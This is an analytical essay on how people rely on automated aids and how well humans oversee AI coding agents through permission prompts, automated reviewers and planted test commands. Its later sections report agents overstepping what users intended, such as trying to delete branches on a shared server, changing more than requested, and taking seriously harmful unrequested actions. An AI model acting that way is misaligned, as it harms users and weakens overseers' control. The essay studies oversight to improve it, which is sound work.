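Even with feedback after every case, operators often don't learn the best policy for when to rely on an aid. Designers and employers can try to help by stating how reliable the aid is, letting operators see it fail in training, marking the outputs most likely to be wrong, or asking operators to make their own decision before they see the aid's advice.

Training and reliability information can change what operators do without improving the results. Operators who check more may only be wasting time, and those who trust an aid less may reject good advice along with bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the goal as telling correct AI advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. This is a good standard when people can check the advice, but not when the best policy is to respond to every alarm the same way. A fairer measure is the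 number of decisions operators get right, minus whatever they gave up to get them right.

### Stating how reliable an aid is

In a 2020 experiment by Du and colleagues, 61 students flew the Michigan drone mission with two aids, one right 74% of the time and the other 90%, for 50 trials each. Every student received one kind of figure about the aids: their overall accuracy, their PPV and NPV, or their hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless cases in which an aid stays silent). Schuler reanalysed the data from 60 of the students, comparing the first 25 trials with each aid to the last 25:

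| Aid | Figures given | Blind compliance | Blind reliance | Points in last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% correct (PPV 0.54, NPV 0.92) | Overall accuracy | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 265 |
| | Hit and correct-rejection rates | 0.34 → 0.31 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 256 |
| | PPV and NPV | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 278 |
| 90% correct (PPV 0.78, NPV 0.97) | Overall accuracy | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 297 |
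| | Hit and correct-rejection rates | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 285 |
| | PPV and NPV | 0.36 → 0.59 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 309 |

The most striking change is in the last row, where students who knew the PPV and NPV of the better aid raised their blind compliance from 36% to 59%. They only caught up with the other two groups, which had started at 57% and 59% and complied slightly less as they went on. Schuler found no significant overall difference in compliance between the two halves.

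The low starting point may have come from the figures the students were given. Students in this group read that 78% of alarms were true, while the others read that the aid was 90% accurate or caught 93% of threats. Anyone who mistook those higher figures for the chance that an alarm was true would have complied too readily at first.

The figures had a clearer effect on how students treated silences. The weaker aid's silences were right 92% of the time, and by the second half, students who knew this accepted 85% of them without checking. Students who knew only that the aid was 74% accurate accepted 49%, and those who knew its hit rate (87%) and correct-rejection rate (69%) accepted 36%. Those two rates could easily suggest that the aid's alarms were more dependable than its silences, when the opposite was true.

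Students with the PPV and NPV also scored highest with both aids, and the type of information had a statistically significant effect on total scores. In the second half, they were 11 to 13 points ahead of students with the overall accuracy and 21 to 24 points ahead of students with the other rates, out of a possible 375. Nearly all of this lead came from steering, as the three groups' detection scores were within two points of each other. Students with the PPV and NPV therefore made decisions about as good as the other groups' with fewer interruptions. Every group had some information, so these results can't show how much better the PPV and NPV are than no information.

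In Schuler's follow-up experiment, three groups of 26 students each used an aid with a PPV of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75 for 100 trials. All the students got feedback after each trial. One group got no other information about the aid's reliability, another was also given the PPV and NPV as percentages, and the third was given them as frequencies (for example, a PPV of 0.67 is 40 true alarms out of 60).

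| Trials | Blind compliance: no information | Percentages | Frequencies | Blind reliance: no information | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 26–50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 51–75 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 76–100 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The informed students reached their final level of compliance about 25 trials before the uninformed students, which Schuler describes as a slightly faster adjustment. The groups did not differ significantly in average compliance or reliance. Their total scores in the last quarter were also close, at 276 without information, 280 with percentages and 284 with frequencies. These small differences are uncertain because Schuler reused the uninformed group from his experiment with five aids.

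Participants got feedback after every trial, so the stated figures probably added little. Schuler's experiment didn't test this, but a stated PPV could be much more useful in a job where operators rarely learn whether the aid was right, because they would have no other way to find it out.

Schuler tried frequencies because they help people calculate. In a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 48 physicians worked out the correct predictive value of a medical test in 46% of cases when given frequencies and in 10% when given probabilities. But the students in the drone study already had the predictive values, so they didn't need to calculate anything.

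Schuler reports that significantly more students accepted nearly every silence when they had frequencies. His result matches a test that counts each student four times, once per quarter, and counting this way makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students with frequencies accepted nearly every silence, compared with five who had percentages and four who had no information. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

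At the end, informed students were still checking about 40% of both alarms and silences. Schuler's estimate of the points lost per check implies that they should have checked neither. To work this out, the students needed to know how much each check lowered their steering score, as well as the PPV and NPV. Designers could also give operators that figure or tell them which policy is best, but Schuler did not test either option.

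### When the stated reliability is wrong

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested how long the effects of incorrect information about an aid's reliability last. In a simulated warehouse, people matched bar codes while also dispatching trucks with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. The experimenters told them the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and another lasted four.

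People initially believed what they were told about the aid's reliability. After the first day, the estimates of those told it was 90% reliable were no longer detectably different from its true reliability. Those told it was 60% reliable were still underestimating it at the end of each experiment, even after four days.

A simple delta rule doesn't predict this difference. Both false figures were off by 15 percentage points, so their effects should have faded equally fast. But people may tend to settle on an estimate that is a little too low, as the students with the best warning lights did in the study by Onnasch and colleagues. If so, people who start at 90% will pass close to the true figure as their estimates fall, while people who start at 60% will stop short of it.

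The false introductions made little difference to how people used the aid. Understating an aid's reliability to make operators more careful therefore seems a bad idea, especially since it left people with a lasting false belief. The effect may have been small partly because people can't tell from overall accuracy how far to trust an alarm or the absence of one.

Explaining how an aid works may help people more than giving them a single accuracy figure. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), instructions about simple features of an aid's algorithm substantially improved how well people and the aid performed together. Such instructions could help people predict which cases the aid will get wrong.

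### Seeing the aid fail in training

Warning people that an aid may fail is often less effective than letting them see it fail. In a training experiment, Bahner and colleagues warned all participants to cross-check a diagnostic aid. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure that this half found out. All participants then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

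Between alarms, people who had experienced misses opened about 19 instrument readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of the group that had experienced misses overlooked it (apparently two of 11 people), compared with 80% of the warned group (apparently eight of ten). By the second miss, the figures were 18% and 22%.

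After a single miss on the job, the second group had therefore learned about as much as the first group had learned from training. The training mainly helped people catch the first miss. That is a large benefit if one missed fault can cause a disaster, but a small one if misses are common and fairly harmless.

The effect of the training did not extend to wrong diagnoses, and 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. Participants who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who missed it had opened 49%.

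Training with one kind of error does not prepare people for the other, according to Bahner and colleagues. In an earlier process-control experiment from their laboratory, people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more while the aid was silent. Another experiment tested 45 people a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses. Any differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the three-hour test.

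Such narrow lessons are reasonable. Bahner's participants had seen the aid miss two faults and diagnose the other eight correctly, so they had good reason to doubt its alarms but not its diagnoses. Training therefore needs to include every kind of error that operators should be ready for.

Training also needs to test whether operators catch errors, because opening the right readings is not enough. In the second space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 students were misled. Six of them had skipped a reading they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report the readings when questioned immediately afterwards. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had the same problem.

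General training about AI doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial in which physicians with AI-literacy training diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the experimenters put errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was about 23 percentage points lower. Both groups had the training, so this comparison can't show whether it helped.

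### Planting test cases during work

After training ends, an employer can keep showing operators errors by planting them among real cases. Airport screening systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. After each one, the system tells the screener it was a test.

Planted errors could be most useful where real ones are rare. Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs a day, 1% of them wrong, and a reviewer checks one in ten. The reviewer will see a real error about once every ten days. If the employer plants ten wrong outputs a day, the reviewer will also see about one of those a day. The employer knows which outputs it planted, so it can measure how many of them the reviewer catches.

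Planting errors makes the AI seem less reliable than it is, because 11 of the 110 outputs are now wrong, which is ten times the real error rate. A reviewer who learns from experience may check far too much. Telling the reviewer the real rate might help, though people often give more weight to what they have experienced. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because learning to spot one kind of error does little to help people spot others.

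In the space-capsule experiment, the error that made students check more thoroughly worked much like one planted on purpose. But it came at the very start, so the experiment can't show how often an employer would need to plant more errors.

### Graded warnings and confidence displays

An ordinary alarm gives the operator the same signal whether a threat is almost certain or barely more likely than usual. A graded warning, also called a likelihood alarm, gives different signals depending on how likely the threat is.

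In Schuler's 100-case example, the aid raises 56 alarms, 32 of them true. If a wrong response to an alarm is 2 points worse than a right one and each check loses 0.5 points, the best policy is to check all 56 alarms, for a total loss of 28 points. If the aid could also label 25 of the alarms "likely" (22 of them true) and the other 31 "possible" (10 of them true), the operator should comply with the likely alarms without checking and check the possible ones. The three false alarms among the likely ones would lose 6 points and the checks would lose 15.5. The total loss would fall to 21.5 points, even though the same cases would set off the alarm.

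Laboratory results for graded alarms are less impressive. Schuler summarises a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, in which six students completed about 8,000 trials while steering with a joystick. A four-level alarm was better than a plain one only when the steering was difficult. In a 2017 radar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, a graded alarm changed how readily people reported a submarine but did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

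AI systems can provide the same kind of information by displaying their confidence in each answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found that people followed an AI more often when it displayed high confidence, but did not make better decisions. People also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure, so they had little to gain by overruling it.

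The benefit of seeing an AI's confidence depends partly on how accurate the person is when the AI is unsure. Suppose an AI is confident in half of all cases, and is right in 90% of those and 60% of the rest. A person who would be right in only 55% of the less confident cases should still follow the AI every time, so their accuracy is 75% with or without the confidence display. If they would be right in 70% of those cases, they should decide them without the AI, which raises their overall accuracy to 80%.

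*Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no benefit from displaying confidence figures on each trial, even though the figures were valid. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a finding that hedging answers in words made people accept less advice without making them more accurate, which suggests they rejected good advice as well as bad.

Some displays may discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty about its answer. When the display marked uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), people agreed with the model more but were no better at detecting its errors. When it marked uncertainty about the relations described in the answer, people followed fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the model's assessment of itself instead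 of independent evidence. This would save time if the assessment were accurate, but it would be a poor way to catch errors that the model makes confidently.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the aid's. Researchers call this and similar interruptions cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that these methods have reduced uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have, at least in tasks with a single decision. In one laboratory experiment with mammograms, people who searched each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks immediately, and raised no more false alarms.

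Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding first also doesn't ensure that people accept enough good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions by themselves and were right 37.0% of the time. They then saw answers from an AI that they knew had been about 76% accurate in the past, and their accuracy rose to 49.8%. When each answer came with an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.

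If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, people would have done far better by accepting all its answers. They knew roughly how accurate the AI was, but may have overestimated their own accuracy. Answering before they saw the AI's answer may also have made them reluctant to change their minds, but the study can't show this because everyone answered first.

Deciding first also takes time in every case, since the operator has to do the task before getting any help. This could be worthwhile when reading a mammogram, because a missed cancer is so harmful, but it would waste much of the benefit of an aid that is nearly always right and whose errors do little damage.

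### Incentives and feedback

Paying people for accuracy can make them more selective about using an AI's advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to an AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know, although its advice was usually wrong. Payments for accuracy led them to ask for and follow the advice less often, and their answers improved. They still admitted ignorance much less often than people without the AI. Following less of the advice was bound to help because most of it was bad, but doing the same with a good AI could lower accuracy.

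Feedback on the right answers has better support, at least when it is frequent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who saw the right answers adjusted quickly to a language model's accuracy. In a second experiment, which withheld the answers, the assistant's reliability made no detectable difference by the final trials to how often it persuaded people or how much it changed their confidence. Some earlier studies found that people could judge advisers without feedback, possibly because they knew enough about the questions to recognise good advice.

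Trust ratings may not show whether feedback has worked. Trust kept falling in Rittenberg's experiment with an improving aid, and the lack of feedback seemed a likely reason. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), people received immediate feedback on their performance, but their trust still did not follow the aid's changing reliability. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's, but this would also happen if they followed every recommendation.

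## Human review of AI outputs and actions

Some AI systems carry out tasks themselves and ask a person to approve certain steps. Coding agents, the best-studied example, write software, run commands, change files and contact other computers. Before some of these actions, the agent shows a permission prompt and waits for the user to approve or reject the action.

A permission prompt works like an alarm with a very low PPV. It appears whenever an action crosses a set boundary, such as connecting to the internet, and most of these actions are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, within OpenAI. Normally, 720 of them would have needed the user's approval, but an automated reviewer handled these instead and rejected seven. If those seven were the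 only harmful ones among the 720, the prompts would have had a PPV of about 0.01, a tenth of the lowest PPV in the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

### How often users approve

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many click through without reading. The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of the actions it handled. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. But users have more reason to reject plans than individual commands, because a harmless plan may still not be what they wanted.

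An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

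Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

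Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers might be more careful with their own files. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a study by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Letting them write rules in advance worked even worse than asking them about each action.

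Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule to allow certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues report similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out many actions that users never review. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a rate of 93%, but the two figures may cover different users and prompts, so they don't establish a trend.

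Clinicians have long had a similar problem with software that warns them about prescriptions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. As with permission prompts, these rates don't measure how many of the decisions were mistakes.

### Less oversight or a different kind

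Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. New users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work it does between a user's message and its next stop.

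Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted to overseeing the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but more frequent interruptions are weak evidence that they oversee it equally well. Users who approve every step can stop an action by rejecting the prompt, while users with automatic approval have to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people were paying less attention overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with harm. About 32% supply missing context or corrections, and 17% happen because Claude Code is slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start.

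Independent data show that users of coding agents often object to the agent's work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result of another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. They objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some or all of it themselves.

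An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in code that people wrote without agents. The projects may have differed in other ways. But a program with a security weakness usually runs normally, so the results would make sense if users object mainly to problems they can see.

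In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed a check, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not reveal the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one user admitted not looking at much of an agent's work unless something wasn't working.

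Developers who give agents more freedom don't seem to make up for it with closer checks elsewhere. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who granted more autonomy tended to do this more, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of less careful code reviewers. The difference was not statistically significant.

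Reviewing an AI agent's code is a poor substitute for reviewing its actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who compared the code before and after the agent's changes were more careful about several kinds of sensitive action. But only 20% of all developers kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

Knowing about past errors was not enough to make people careful. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock,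 Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar tolerance among 51 daily chatbot users. Ten hours before a meeting, one business owner's chatbot failed to deliver the investor presentation it had promised. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. The study recruited only daily users, so it left out anyone who had given up on chatbots after an error.

People can also become worse at the task they are supposed to oversee. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such a growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. If the AI caused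 the decline, the doctors would also have become less able to notice growths the AI missed.

Experienced users of coding agents therefore still oversee them, but largely by reacting to visible problems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue by verifying the results. Reacting to visible problems can work well when a mistake is easy to see and undo, but it offers little protection against a leaked password, because the damage is done before anything looks wrong.

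### When a review is worth the effort

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. Reviewing an action takes 1 unit of effort, and the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions and never rejects a harmless one. Reviewing everything takes 1,000 units and prevents four harmful actions, so it is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful action is worth more than 250 units of effort.

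The reviewer could also check only a tenth of the actions, either at random or by risk. Suppose the riskiest-looking 100 actions include four of the five harmful ones. The table shows the total loss under each policy, counting both the reviews and the harm that gets through:

| Policy | Total loss if each harmful action costs 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
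| Review everything | 1,100 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Review a random tenth | 560 | 1,250 | 4,700 | 9,300 |
| Review the riskiest tenth | 280 | 550 | 1,900 | 3,700 |

Reviewing by risk is best when a harmful action causes a loss of between about 31 and 1,125 units. Above that, the one harmful action that looks safe causes enough loss to justify reviewing everything. Reviewing a random tenth of actions is never the best policy for preventing harm, because its loss is always between those of approving everything and reviewing everything.

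Random reviews can still reveal harmful actions that look safe. In the example, the reviewer could also check a random tenth of the safe-looking actions, but would catch a harmful one only about once in every 12,500 proposed actions. One reviewer would learn very little from this, so a company would need to pool results from many reviewers.

The example assumes that reviewers stay equally careful however many actions they review, but Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to doubt this. If full reviews caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, reviewing everything would be worthwhile only if each harmful action caused a loss of more than about 1,470 units. If they caught 5%, the threshold would be 4,000. Reviewing by risk may therefore have a second advantage, because people may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them and a larger share concern real problems.

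Clicking through prompts quickly can be sensible when mistakes do little harm. A glance that takes a tenth of the effort of a full review and catches 13.6% of harmful actions is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 147 units of damage. Fully reviewing everything is better than glancing only when the damage exceeds about 271 units. Many agent mistakes probably fall below both thresholds. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared to be irreversible.

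Some companies and users already decide what to review based on risk. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company lets low-risk everyday actions go ahead and stops higher-risk ones for review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for all his own coding but switches it off when the agent reviews code for him, because that work affects other teams.

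The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues only partly followed this approach. 21% said they often let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for letting it use the internet or connected tools. But developers of safety-critical systems, who have the most reason to review actions closely because a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

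### What the reviewer contributes

If a person approves everything an AI proposes, it is unclear in what sense the person made the decision. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer propose a measure of this in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They define a person's causal responsibility as

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the aid's output. H(X) is the entropy of the choice, a standard measure of how hard it is to predict. H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains once we know the aid's output. The ratio H(X | Y)/H(X) is 0 if the output determines the person's choice, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help predict it.

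For an aid that recommends each of two options half the time, the measure gives these values:

| Share of recommendations the person follows | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 100% |

An operator who always follows the aid contributes nothing beyond what the aid does, even if following it is the best policy. At the cheese factory studied by Douer and colleagues, the calculated best policy was to flush the tank after every alert, which made the operator's responsibility zero. The shift supervisor, finance chief and quality manager still considered the operator fully responsible for the ruined milk. The only control-room operator in the study thought the operator's responsibility was low. Only five people took part, but their disagreement illustrates how managers can blame someone for following a policy that is right on average.

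A person can have a high responsibility score without contributing anything useful. Someone who ignored the aid and flipped a coin would score 100%. In the factory-inspector experiment, students with hard-to-judge rectangles and the better aid should have had a responsibility of 12%. They averaged 46%, and would have made better decisions by always following the aid.

The measure is also hard to apply to permission prompts. An agent that asks for permission always recommends approval, so its recommendation never helps predict what the user will do. A user who rejected a random 3% of prompts would therefore score 100%. For a user who approved everything, the score would be zero divided by zero. A more useful measure would count the harmful actions that the user stopped.

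People can contribute usefully when they know things the AI does not. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. A computer model gave them a risk score for each case, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

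These workers had their own information from the call and case records, so a wrong score could conflict with what they already knew. A developer looking at an unfamiliar command may have little to compare it with. The study doesn't show that the workers caught every error, but it is good evidence that people in real jobs don't simply defer to a model.

### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on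 it.

These rules cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not ordinary software development. The Act originally required most duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

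Ben Green criticises this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight can then create a false sense of security and let governments adopt flawed algorithms while the overseer takes the blame. Green would require public agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit their case for public review, before they use an algorithm.

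The permission-prompt experiments support Green's concern. Knowing about automation bias seems unlikely to solve the problem alone. Most developers Wu and colleagues surveyed were very concerned about excessive agent permissions and unsafe commands, but the more concerned developers did not use safeguards more.

The child-abuse study is the best evidence against Green's claim about people's abilities, because the workers in it partly recognised wrong scores. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can be effective, but that the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. The AI Act reflects some of these conditions by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

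These replies don't remove the need for the evidence Green asks for. Whether an overseer understands enough depends on the job and the system, and could change as the overseer gets used to the system. Article 14 requires companies to make effective oversight possible, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could provide a clear display and a stop button and still have reviewers who miss most harmful outputs.

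### How AI agents differ from laboratory alarms

The alarm experiments help explain why people click through prompts, but they are a less reliable guide to how well people can oversee an agent.

In laboratory experiments, an alarm usually keeps the same hit rate and false-alarm rate throughout a session, but a company can replace an AI agent's model at any time, which may make the user's experience with the agent out of date. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less was probably a sensible response to a better agent. But a new model can make errors its users have never seen, and the training experiments suggest that people who have learned to look for one kind of error may not look for others.

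Agents' outputs are also much more varied. In the alarm experiments, a threat was either present or absent. An agent can write a program that works but is needlessly complicated, or do what the user asked and then change something else. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky or destructive command. A single figure for an agent's reliability would combine merely annoying problems with dangerous ones.

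Checking code is also less reliable than checking was in the drone and chemical-plant experiments, where anyone who checked could find out the truth within seconds. A developer can read every line of a program and still miss a defect. In the survey, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

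Whether an action is harmful can also depend on facts that the prompt doesn't show. Uploading code to a company's private storage is routine, but the same command leaks the code if the destination is public. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer. To judge such a command, a reviewer has to know what it does and what the user wanted. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what the user intended.

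These differences make the best policy harder to find for agents than for alarms. A user may never have enough similar cases to estimate how often a kind of action is harmful, and a review may not reveal whether an action was harmful.

### Measuring whether oversight works

You can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by their approval rate. Suppose two people each review 1,000 actions, five of them harmful, and both approve 97%. One reads every prompt and rejects 30 actions, including four of the harmful ones. The other rejects 30 at random, which on average catches about one harmful action per 6,700 reviews.

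Companies need to measure how many planted harmful actions reviewers catch, as Anthropic's experiment did. They should also record how many harmless actions reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted harmful action.

Measuring one reviewer accurately takes many planted actions. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Companies could get a more precise average by combining results from many reviewers, though this would hide differences between them.

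The catch rate also needs measuring repeatedly, because reviewers may become less careful over time. Planting errors at random points in a session would show whether this happens as prompts accumulate. Repeating the tests over months, and after each new model, would show whether reviewers' checking still suits the agent they are using. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. An agent that permanently stopped asking about a type of action after ten quick approvals could be relying on decisions the reviewer made while tired.

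If an automated reviewer checks the same actions as a person, companies should measure what the person adds. In Anthropic's experiment, human review added six catches out of 1,053. A person might add much more by reviewing plans, where they can use their knowledge of what they want, than by approving individual commands.

Companies can also track harm that review fails to prevent, but such data are hard to interpret. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is. Randomly assigning similar work to manual or automatic approval would give a fairer comparison.
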